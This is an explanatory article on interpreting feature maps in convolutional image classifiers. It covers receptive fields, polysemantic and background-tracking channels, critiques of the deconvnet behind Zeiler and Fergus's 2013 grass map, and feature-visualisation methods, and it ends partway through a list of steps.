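# Mixed and background-tracking feature maps in image classifiers

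## What a feature map is and why some are hard to read

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into layers of number grids, then into a probability for each label it can give, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Each grid, called a feature map, records how strongly one small pattern detector, called a filter, responds at every position in the image. Researchers often try to explain such a classifier one map at a time. To find out what a map detects, they usually start with the photographs that produce its strongest responses. Often these photographs have an obvious theme, such as dog faces or printed text. Sometimes they seem to have nothing in common, and it is unclear whether the map mixes several things or the viewer has missed what the photographs share.

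### From image to feature map

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, for example, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, sorted under 1,000 labels. The input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 147 weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours. A filter starts in one corner, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves two pixels along (its stride) and repeats this until it has covered the image.

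Rectification then replaces every negative sum with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, again moving two steps at a time, so the grid shrinks. After a contrast adjustment across the maps, the first layer outputs 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 numbers. The second layer takes those maps as its input, just as the first took the colour planes, and each later layer takes the maps from the layer before it. A filter in a deep layer therefore responds to arrangements of the patterns that earlier layers respond to.

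Before pooling, the activation of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u=0}^{m-1}\sum_{v=0}^{m-1} w_{k,c}(u,v)\;x_c(si+u,\;sj+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is grid number $c$ of the layer below, $m$ the width of the filter, $s$ its stride, $w_{k,c}$ its weights and $b_k$ a constant. The weights do not depend on $i$ or $j$. The same filter passes over the whole image, which is why a map shows where a pattern occurs as well as how strongly. "Channel" is another name for the feature map, and many papers call the whole channel a "neuron" or a "unit".

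Training adjusts all the weights together so that the final labels come out right more often, and each filter ends up with whatever pattern helped. Because nobody assigns these patterns, researchers have to find out afterwards what each channel responds to.

The first five of this network's eight layers are convolutional. The fifth has 256 channels, and pooling reduces each channel's map to 6 by 6, which gives 9,216 numbers in total. The next two layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every number in the layer below, and the final layer gives label probabilities. The fifth layer is a "middle" layer in the loose sense people usually intend, which is any layer between the input and the output. It is also the last convolutional layer, and its patterns are the most complex that still have a position in the image.

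### How much of the image one activation depends on

An activation's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect that activation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a small example. A 2 by 2 filter passes over a 3 by 3 grid, and each number it produces depends on four inputs. A second 2 by 2 filter, applied to the result, produces a single number that depends on all nine inputs.

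For a simple stack of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the field as

$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the window width of operation $l$ and $s_i$ the stride of operation $i$. Pooling counts as an operation, since it also slides a window. Each operation adds its window width less one, multiplied by all the strides before it. The multiplication is needed because neighbours in a deep map stand for places many pixels apart in the image.

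*Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) lists the window sizes and strides of a network modelled on Zeiler and Fergus's. The calculation below uses those values.

| Operation | Window width | Stride | Image pixels between neighbouring inputs | Pixels added | Field width so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 filter | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
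| Layer 1 pooling | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Layer 2 filter | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 27 |
| Layer 2 pooling | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 43 |
| Layer 3 filter | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 75 |
| Layer 4 filter | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 107 |
| Layer 5 filter | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 139 |

One fifth-layer activation can thus depend on a square 139 pixels wide, which covers nearly two fifths of the 224-by-224-pixel image. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, almost any such square that includes the dog's head also includes some lawn. Nearly every activation in the layer therefore has some background in its input, though a particular channel may or may not use it.

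The 139 pixels are also an upper limit, because pixels inside the field do not count equally. A central pixel can affect the activation by many more routes through the layers than a pixel at the edge can. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to it. Their proof relies on assumptions that trained networks do not satisfy, such as weights being independent of the signals passing through them, and they observed that the effective field widens during training.

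Measurements on trained networks also show that a channel responds mainly to part of its theoretical field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered small squares of an image one at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded how much each covering changed a channel's activation. They used the architecture of AlexNet, the 2012 network from which Zeiler and Fergus also started. After the last pooling step, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide and the measured one about 70. At the fourth convolutional layer, the widths were 131 and 60 pixels. If similar proportions hold in the network of Zeiler and Fergus, most of a fifth-layer response depends on a region some 50 to 65 pixels across. Much of the full 139-pixel crop then barely affected the response, and the part that did may lie on the dog or on the grass.

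In later networks, even the theoretical receptive field no longer limits which part of the image can affect an activation. Araujo, Norris and Sim calculate a receptive field of 483 pixels for the final feature maps of ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, so each activation there can draw on the entire image.

### Four explanations for top images without a theme

To see what a channel responds to, researchers run a large set of images through the network, rank them by the channel's highest activation and cut out the receptive field around each peak. These cutouts are called the channel's top images, or top patches. For some channels, they share a theme that is easy to state. He and colleagues show fifth-layer filters that respond most to a circle, to a ∧ shape and to a ∨ shape. A viewer who sorts the pictures by object could miss even these themes, because they are outlines rather than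 kinds of object.

Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers 60 top images per channel, with the less relevant regions masked out, and asked them to name what the images had in common and mark those that did not fit. In around 60% of the channels in each layer, more than 75% of the images fit the theme the worker named. The other 40% or so scored lower. A low score has at least four possible causes, and the score alone does not show which one applies.

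The channel may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two or more features with no shared meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a channel in Google's InceptionV1 classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe one in ResNet-50 that responds to digital clocks and cauliflower. A common conjecture is that networks produce such channels by superposition, which means packing more features into a layer than it has channels. If a channel is polysemantic, a search for a single theme behind its top images will fail.

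Alternatively, the images may share something that the viewer has overlooked. Zeiler and Fergus report a fifth-layer map whose top patches look unrelated, and they interpret it as responding to the grass behind the objects. A map is background-tracking if its response follows the scenery around the labelled object. Such a map may well be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one feature, in which case it is confusing only because the viewer looked at the objects. Viewers can also overlook cues other than scenery. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of channels that turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background.

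The images may also show one thing in very different forms. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call such units multifaceted. Their main example is the output unit for "grocery store", which responds to rows of produce and also to a shop front seen from the car park. The unit for "bell pepper" responds to red, yellow and green peppers, whole or cut. They examined hidden channels as well as output units in a close copy of AlexNet, and found several facets in every layer, with more in the higher layers. The dog-head detector that Olah and colleagues describe is another example, since it responds to a dog's head from any angle.

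Finally, there may be no feature that anyone could describe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a coherent unit of information that the network reuses across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. Zhou and colleagues had a related worry that networks might recognise objects from parts people have no words for. A network might, for example, recognise faces equally well from pieces other than the mouth, eyes and nose. This explanation is difficult to establish, because a channel that nobody can describe may only be one that nobody has described yet. The detectors of fine and smooth detail would have seemed impossible to describe until someone worked out what they do.

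A feature map can also fit more than one of these explanations. For example, it might respond to grass in most of its top images and to something unrelated in the rest.

### What counts as unrelated

The hardest distinction is between polysemantic and multifaceted channels. Both have top images that fall into distinct groups, and they differ only in whether the groups belong together. For an output unit, groups belong together if they share a training label, as produce shelves and shop fronts share "grocery store". A hidden channel has no label, so a person has to decide. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face detector that responds to both human and lion faces. Most people would accept "face" as one feature but probably not "cat or car", and there is no rule for how broad a single concept can be.

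The word "feature" also has no settled definition, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models. They write that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends partly on what one is willing to count as a single feature. They also consider monosemanticity extremely hard to prove. A neuron might have another trigger so rare that no ordinary sample of inputs would contain it. One of their neurons responds to French text and looks monosemantic, but it also fires on French names in text that is not French.

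Several groups have tried to replace judgement with a formula. Hesse and colleagues start from channels that matter to the classification of at least two classes. For each class they compute a vector that lists how much every channel in the preceding layer contributes, on average, to the channel under study. They call the channel polysemantic for classes $t_1$ and $t_2$ if

$$\cos\big(\mathrm{ARV}(t_1),\,\mathrm{ARV}(t_2)\big)<\gamma$$

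where ARV is the vector of average contributions. The idea is that one concept shared by two classes, say by two breeds of dog, should reach the channel through much the same inputs, whereas unrelated concepts should arrive through different ones. By the same logic a grass channel ought to pass as monosemantic, since grass is grass whatever stands on it. With $\gamma$ set at 0.5, the channel for clocks and cauliflower qualifies as polysemantic, with a similarity of 0.47. A threshold of 0.45 would have cleared it, although nobody who saw the pictures would have changed their mind.

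Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, define polysemanticity using a channel's 50 top image patches. They multiply three scores: how cleanly the patches fall into clusters, how well the clusters match the class labels, and how clearly CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can name each cluster. A detector of dog heads whose patches sort neatly by breed could score high on all three, so this index may count as polysemantic what Nguyen and colleagues would call multifaceted. Their estimate of how much clustering arises by chance is also flawed, because they obtain it by rotating the data, which preserves all distances and so cannot remove the clusters.

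*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers another measure, based on whether groups of a channel's example images point in different semantic directions. How best to measure polysemanticity was still an open question in late 2026. *CBM-Bench* (2026), which evaluates classifiers that base their decisions on a layer of concepts, found that an entropy-based score rated every model it tested as polysemantic. The paper attributes this to the score's limits and proposes a new one. Both scores correlated with the judgements of human viewers, the new one more strongly. Researchers still use human judgement as the standard for checking such scores.

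The networks under study have changed. The classic examples come from AlexNet and its relatives and from InceptionV1. The two 2025 papers on disentangling use ResNet-50, which is still convolutional, while the SemanticLens study used vision transformers as well as ResNet and VGG networks. It also used several foundation models (large models trained for general purposes), including DINOv2 and Mobile-CLIP. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and each patch can use information from all the others from the first layer on. Its units can be polysemantic in the same sense as a channel, but they have no limited receptive field to crop, and findings about background in the older networks cannot be assumed to hold for them.

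## The images that excite a map most, and the grass example of 2013

The simplest way to study a feature map is to collect the images that excite it most. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the features mixed in one channel, still begins this way. These images show what was in view when the response was high, but not which part caused it. To find that part, Zeiler and Fergus added a second technique, the deconvnet, and relied on it when they interpreted one puzzling map as a response to grass. Later work has given strong reasons to doubt the deconvnet, while ranking images has more ordinary limits.

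### Nine patches per map

Zeiler and Fergus ran their trained network on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, which they had not used for training. They randomly selected maps in layers 2 to 5, found the nine highest activations in each, and cut out the image patch that produced each activation.

Earlier researchers had looked for a single best image per unit by adjusting pixels until the response peaked. Zeiler and Fergus objected that one such image gives no information about a unit's invariances, meaning the changes to an image that leave the response high. Nine real patches can show some of these invariances. For instance, one of their fifth-layer maps responds to keyboards, and its patches show keyboards in different poses.

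Each patch covers the whole receptive field, so the nine patches can differ a lot even if the map responds to the same thing in all of them.

### How the deconvnet works

A deconvnet runs the operations of a trained network in reverse, from one activation back to the pixels. Zeiler had earlier helped develop such networks as a way of learning features without labels. The 2013 version learns nothing and reuses the classifier's own filters. It works as follows:

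1. Run the image through the classifier. In every pooling window, record which position held the largest number. These records are called switches.
2. Keep the activation under study and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: move each value to the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: apply the transposed filters of the layer. Each remaining value writes a copy of the filter, multiplied by that value, onto the grid below, and overlapping copies add up.
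6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer, leaving out step 3 where the classifier did not pool, until the result is an image.

Suppose the reverse pass brings a value of 5 to a pooling window whose largest number was in the top left corner. The 5 goes to that corner, and a filter there with weights 2, −1 and 0 adds 10, −5 and 0 to the grid below. The next rectification removes the −5 unless another copy of the filter cancels it. The reverse pass therefore carries only positive contributions from layer to layer. It also skips the contrast adjustment that the classifier applies on the way up.

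Most of this procedure is the same as backpropagation, the standard way of computing a gradient. The gradient of an activation gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if the pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that the two computations differ only at the rectification step. If $R$ is the value coming down from above and $y$ is the number that entered the rectification on the way up, the value passed on is

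$$T_{\text{gradient}}=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } y>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad T_{\text{deconvnet}}=\max(0,R)$$

The gradient keeps a value if the unit was active for this image, while the deconvnet keeps it if the value itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Zeiler and Fergus reason that because feature maps are never negative, a valid reconstruction of one should not be negative either. In a footnote, they report that they also tried the gradient's rule and found the pictures "significantly less clear", though a clear picture is not necessarily faithful.

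### The map in layer 5, row 1, column 2

Zeiler and Fergus printed the nine patches for each selected map beside the nine corresponding deconvnet projections. They write that the patches for the layer 5 map in row 1, column 2 "appear to have little in common", but that the projections reveal that the map focuses on the grass in the background, not the objects in front.

They use this example to illustrate that patches generally vary more than the structures that excite a map. They describe the grass map in only one sentence, along with its pictures. They did not count how often the map responds to grass elsewhere in the dataset, or how often it responds when there is no grass. The row and column give the map's position in the printed figure, but they do not identify its channel in the network because the figure shows a random selection of maps.

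### The occlusion check

Zeiler and Fergus used three photographs to test whether the projections correspond to what excites a map. For each photograph, they picked the fifth-layer map with the strongest response, then moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the map's total activation at every position.

| Label of the photograph | What the strongest map followed | What the classifier's answer depended on |
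|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound | Human faces | The dog |

When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, the map's activity dropped sharply. They concluded that the projection corresponds to the structure that stimulates the map, and that this validates their other projections.

That conclusion goes well beyond what three of the layer's 256 maps can support. The grass map was not among the three, which all responded to something compact enough for a small square to hide. Grass usually surrounds the object, so a square that covers some of it leaves the rest visible, and the total activation might barely change.

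The check also mostly confirms where in the image an activation comes from. A fifth-layer activation depends on a limited region of the image, so covering that region would weaken it even if the deconvnet only redrew whatever was there. Location may be enough when a dog's face fills the region, but not when an object stands on a lawn, because the object and the grass lie in the same region and location can't show which of them excites the map.

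The last column of the table shows that in two of the three photographs, the classifier's answer depended on something other than what excited the strongest map. Zeiler and Fergus explain this for the Afghan hound by the classifier's use of many maps at once. A map that responds to grass would likewise not show that the network identifies dogs by the grass around them.

### Changing the neuron hardly changes the picture

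Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, asked whether a deconvnet picture describes the chosen neuron at all. They pointed out that information about the neuron enters the picture both through the choice of which activation to keep and through the switches, which come from an image selected because it excites the neuron. A picture could therefore appear to show what the neuron responds to merely because of how the image was selected.

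To separate the two routes, they ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house, kept the switches fixed, and started the reverse pass from three points: the most active neuron, another neuron picked at random, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons. They repeated this for the last pooling layer, which is at the same depth as the grass map's layer, and for the final layer before the label probabilities. The three pictures barely differed, particularly for the final layer. They concluded that the picture depends mainly on the recorded information and is a poor direct characterisation of the neuron, especially in deep layers.

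The pictures from the two layers did cover different amounts of the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to the size of the receptive field, which depends on the architecture, not on what the network has learned. A deconvnet picture can therefore seem to pick out one part of the scene when it only shows the extent of the receptive field.

They also measured how much the recorded information reveals about the image by training networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output plus different extra information. Reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches than with the rectification masks, which record which units were active. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations*, also stress that the deconvnet uses information beyond the activations it is supposed to explain, and cite earlier evidence that it does not work properly without the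 switches.

In another experiment, they used the reversed networks, starting from the strongest output of the final layer, to find the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. The score was intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area covered by either. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1% and the deconvnet 48.3%. Using the same blob for every photograph scored 46.3%, so the deconvnet highlighted the object almost no more than its surroundings. If the same holds for projections from the fifth layer, grass in a projection is weak evidence that the map responds selectively to grass.

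These results come from standard versions of AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper network from 2014. Mahendran and Vedaldi's deconvnet pictures were less sharp than those of 2013. They suspected this was because Zeiler and Fergus had used a modified network, but they could not obtain a copy to check. The neuron may have mattered more in that network, although no published work shows that it did.

### Why the deconvnet redraws its input

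In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that this behaviour occurs because a deconvnet in a network with max pooling approximately recovers the input image, whichever output it starts from.

They begin with a small network whose weights are random. It has one layer of filters $w_i$, which it applies to image patches $y_j$, and one layer of weights $V$ that lead to the outputs. Output $k$ is

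$$f_k(x)=\sum_i\sum_j V_{ij,k}\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot y_j)$$

Now run the network in reverse from output $k$, passing a value on only if it is positive and the filter was active on the way up. This stricter rule belongs to guided backpropagation, a close relative of the deconvnet. The reverse pass then writes onto the location of patch $j$ the sum

$$\sum_i \max(0,V_{ij,k})\;w_i\;\mathbf{1}[\,w_i\cdot y_j>0\,]$$

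where the last factor is 1 if filter $i$ was active on the patch and 0 if it was not. Every filter in the sum resembles the patch at least slightly, since its product with the patch is positive. In all other respects the filters are random, and their differences cancel out when there are many of them. For weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average is

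$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\;\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\,\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. Put all the patches back in their places and the input image reappears. The output $k$ affects the sum only through the positive weights $\max(0,V_{ij,k})$. These are random too, and they average to the same constant for every output.

The deconvnet does not check whether a filter was active. Without pooling, it adds up filters whether or not they resemble the patch, and the result is noise. With max pooling, the switches send values back only to positions that held the largest number in their window. If the window size is suitable, the filter was active at most of these positions, so the deconvnet behaves much like guided backpropagation.

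The recovery is never perfect, because pooling only approximates the condition. A window with no active positions still has a switch, and an active position that was not the largest in its window receives no value. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors may explain the odd texture-like patterns they observed in deconvnet pictures.

Their experiments fit the theory. In a random network with 256 filters, the deconvnet produced noise, and adding a max-pooling layer made the input recognisable. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the deconvnet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed markedly, but the deconvnet picture stayed almost the same. Finally, they compared the pictures for two randomly chosen labels on each of 10,000 photographs.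 The average difference was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet.

The derivation assumes independent random weights, many filters and patches of roughly equal contrast, but the weights of trained filters are not independent and random. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues argue only for partial recovery, in which the learned filters let some patches through and block others regardless of the chosen label. Part of that argument relies on the fully connected layers, where units have similar distributions of weights, but a projection from the fifth layer never passes through those layers. The theory therefore makes recovery plausible for a fifth-layer map like the grass map but does not prove it. The closest direct evidence is Mahendran and Vedaldi's swap of neurons at the same depth.

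Later tests support the criticism. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting from the last layer, and found that deconvnet pictures did not depend on the later layers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports the same for VGG-16, by eye and by measurement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes from a similar failure of guided backpropagation that a picture that hardly depends on a model's parameters cannot, on its own, support strong claims about the model's reasoning.

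Zeiler and Fergus chose the deconvnet's rule over the gradient's because it gave clearer pictures. According to Nie and colleagues, those pictures are clear because the rule redraws the photograph, so their clarity now seems a weaker reason to prefer the deconvnet.

### What remains of the grass interpretation

The criticisms do not apply to the selection of the nine patches, because Zeiler and Fergus ranked images by the map's own activations, without using the deconvnet. If all nine patches contain grass, as their description implies, this is evidence about the map however poor the projections are.

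Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If half of all patches in the dataset contained grass, nine random patches would all contain it about once in 512 draws, so one such map among 256 would not be surprising. If only a tenth did, the odds would be one in a billion. The true share is probably much closer to a tenth than to a half.

The harder problem is that patches with grass also tend to contain green, fine dense texture, daylight and animals. A map that responds to any of these could have the same nine top patches. The projections were the only evidence that the map responds to the grass itself, and the later work weakens that evidence.

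Nobody appears to have tested this, so the following assessment is an inference. Zeiler and Fergus report that the projections showed the grass and not the objects, which favours their interpretation, because a deconvnet that simply redrew each patch would have shown both. The map's own weights are a natural candidate for what suppressed the objects, but the filters in the lower layers, which every fifth-layer map shares, could also have done it. Grass is full of fine edges that excite such filters, and a smooth object has fewer. The deconvnet also adds texture that a viewer could easily take for grass. The highlighted grass may therefore partly reflect the method.

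To help decide between these readings, one could take the same nine patches and, as a control, project a different fifth-layer map from the same position. If the grass stood out again, the highlighting would be weak evidence about the original map. One could also cover the grass and the object in turn and compare the drops in activation. A better test would be to place the same object on different backgrounds.

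No later study appears to have re-examined this map with any of these methods. This may be partly because the network was hard to obtain, as Mahendran and Vedaldi found. The grass map is best treated as a plausible but unconfirmed example of a background-tracking map.

Zhou and colleagues' test of covering small squares makes such maps more plausible without relying on the deconvnet. In a network trained to recognise scenes, their workers labelled one channel "ocean" and judged that 93% of its top images fitted. They labelled another "shrubs", but only 54% of its top images fitted. These channels respond to the kind of material that forms the background in a photograph of an object. In a scene network, however, the ocean is part of what the scene label describes, so the result does not show that a network trained on objects also devotes channels to scenery.

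The doubts about the deconvnet also apply to other claims about background. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing and Comparing AlexNet and VGG using Deconvolutional Layers*, projected whole layers back to pixels and concluded that AlexNet keeps more unrelated background in its last convolutional layer than VGG-16 does. But AlexNet has three pooling layers and VGG-16 has five, so their switches differ, and that alone might make the pictures differ. Yu and colleagues also found that a larger share of activations is zero in the high layers of VGG-16. This measurement does not depend on the deconvnet, but it does not show that the missing activity concerned the background.

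### What top images leave out

Even without a deconvnet, the top nine images give a narrow view of a map. They are 0.018% of the 50,000 validation images. Each fifth-layer map has 13 by 13 positions before pooling, so it produces 8.45 million activations over the validation set, and the nine strongest are about one in a million of these.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect on the network comes from the images that excite it most. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each validation image. They ranked the images by the channel's average activation over all positions, whereas Zeiler and Fergus ranked single activations. The table gives the share of the total effect, counting both helpful and harmful changes.

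| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that excite a map most have almost nine times the effect of 15 average images. But more than 99% of the total effect comes from other images, which an explanation based on top images does not cover.

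Weaker responses sometimes have the same cause as strong ones, and then seeing only the strongest matters little. One channel in the last group of layers responds to birds throughout its range of activations, though to different kinds of bird at different strengths. Another responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a viewer who saw only its top images would call it a snow channel. Similarly, a map whose nine strongest patches all contain grass could respond to something else at moderate strength.

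In an earlier paper, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), Oikarinen and Weng looked at images from wider ranges of activation for the channels that were easiest to interpret. Their automatic descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images fairly well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different concepts. They caution that this is partly expected, because a dataset has a limited number of images of any one thing. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 images per label, or 0.1% of the total. A perfect detector for one label would run out of matching images after those 50, and the next images would look unrelated. A change of theme further down the ranking therefore doesn't prove that a channel is polysemantic.

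Cropping can also hide what the images share. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) uses AlexNet's features to predict where people look in a picture, and it shows nine top patches for each of the most useful features. One feature seems to respond to whatever stands out from its surroundings, such as the sign of a bar, two people in a desert, or the odd item in a visual search test. The patches have no object in common, and one can see how they are related only by viewing each patch within its whole image.

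Some influences on a channel cannot appear in its top images. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study channels that encode the absence of a concept, meaning that the concept's presence lowers their activation. They built a small network with an output that responds to left-to-right movement, provided that nothing moves from right to left. The top patches show the left-to-right movement but don't reveal that movement the other way would suppress the response. They propose also looking for inputs that minimize the activation, measured before rectification. If some object suppresses the grass map, the map's nine patches would lack that object, and viewers wouldn't notice it was missing.

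Finally, top images depend on the dataset searched. *DUNE* notes that the choice of dataset defines which concepts one can find. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) notes that automatic labels for channels can also change with the images and the list of concepts used.

Zhou and colleagues searched about 200,000 photographs, half centred on objects and half showing scenes. Of the 100 images with the highest average activation in the last hidden layer, 78% came from the object half for a network trained on objects, compared with 24% for a network trained on scenes. Searching only one half would have missed many of these images for one of the networks.

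This dependence may have created the puzzle of the grass map. Every ImageNet photograph is labelled for its main object, so the top images for a map that responds to grass will almost always have assorted objects in front. In a collection of landscapes, the same map's top nine images might all have been empty meadows, and they would have looked related. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that searching a dataset can miss informative images and makes it difficult to tell which part of an image matters. It describes an alternative, synthesising an image that excites the channel, which does not require a collection of photographs.

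## Images synthesised to excite a map

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen channel responds strongly. Because the method uses no input photograph, the resulting image cannot simply repeat one, as deconvnet pictures tend to. Researchers have used it to argue that some channels mix unrelated features, and the best-known example is InceptionV1's channel for cats and cars. But the method can also produce images unlike any photograph, and a channel may respond to these for reasons that have little to do with its normal behaviour.

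### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Let $f(x)$ be the channel's response to an image $x$. The procedure computes the gradient of $f$ and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes this step as

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the image changes. After many steps the image approaches a local maximum, where no small change would raise the response further. A very different image might still excite the channel more.

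One also has to choose which of the channel's activations to raise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly raised all of them at once. An image that repeats a pattern everywhere scores higher on this objective than one that shows it once, so the resulting images are often filled with repeated patterns.

The calculation passes back through the pooling layers and uses their switches, as the deconvnet does, but these switches come from the synthetic image and change with it, so they carry no information about any photograph. Olah and colleagues argue that such an image establishes a causal link, because everything in it is there to make the channel respond more.

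Photographs alone often cannot show which of several features that occur together excites a map. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* gives the example of a channel whose top images show dog heads. The channel might respond to heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The synthesised image combines snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which suggests that the channel responds to heads. The same method could help separate grass from the animals and daylight that accompany it in photographs, but nobody appears to have published a synthesised image for the grass map of 2013.

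### Regularisers

Plain gradient ascent produces noise and fine repetitive patterns to which the network responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit quirks of a network to change its output. They suspect that strides and pooling are partly responsible, since both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, $R$, which penalises unnatural images, and look for

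$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big(f(x)-R(x)\big)$$

One common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1. The penalty suppresses noise, but it also discourages real edges and fine texture, which could be a problem for a channel that responds to grass.

Another approach transforms the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps per image. Before each one, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also adjusted the strengths of waves of different frequencies instead of individual pixels, which reduced the fine patterns further.

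The strongest regulariser is a model that has learned what photographs look like. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, adjusts the text prompt of the image generator Stable Diffusion until the generated picture excites the chosen neurons. Such pictures look realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the classifier and which come from the generator. If most of the dogs in the generator's training data were outdoors, it may add a lawn that the channel does not respond to. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cautions that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network, and that an unnatural image may be needed to reveal a spurious feature.

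### Several images for one channel

A single synthesised image may show only one of the things that excite a channel. To find others, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p} a_i(p)\,a_j(p)$$

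Here $a_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. They then add to the objective a diversity term

$$C=-\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_m)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_n)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_m)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_n)\rVert}$$

where $m$ and $n$ run over the images and vec writes a matrix out as one long list. The term is higher when the matrices are less alike. Because each entry is a sum over positions, moving the same pattern to another corner gains almost nothing.

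For one channel, the ordinary method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes, but all shared a furry texture. The channel's top photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. But because the term pushes the images to differ, it can also introduce unrelated details. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give eyes as an example.

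Nguyen and colleagues had earlier obtained variety from the starting point. Their multifaceted feature visualisation works as follows:

1. Collect images that excite the unit. For a hidden unit, these are the top 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images, or patches of them. For an output unit, they are the roughly 1,300 training photographs with its label.
2. Describe each image by its activations in a layer of the network.
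3. Compress these descriptions to two numbers each and sort them into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and start gradient ascent from this blurred average instead of from noise.
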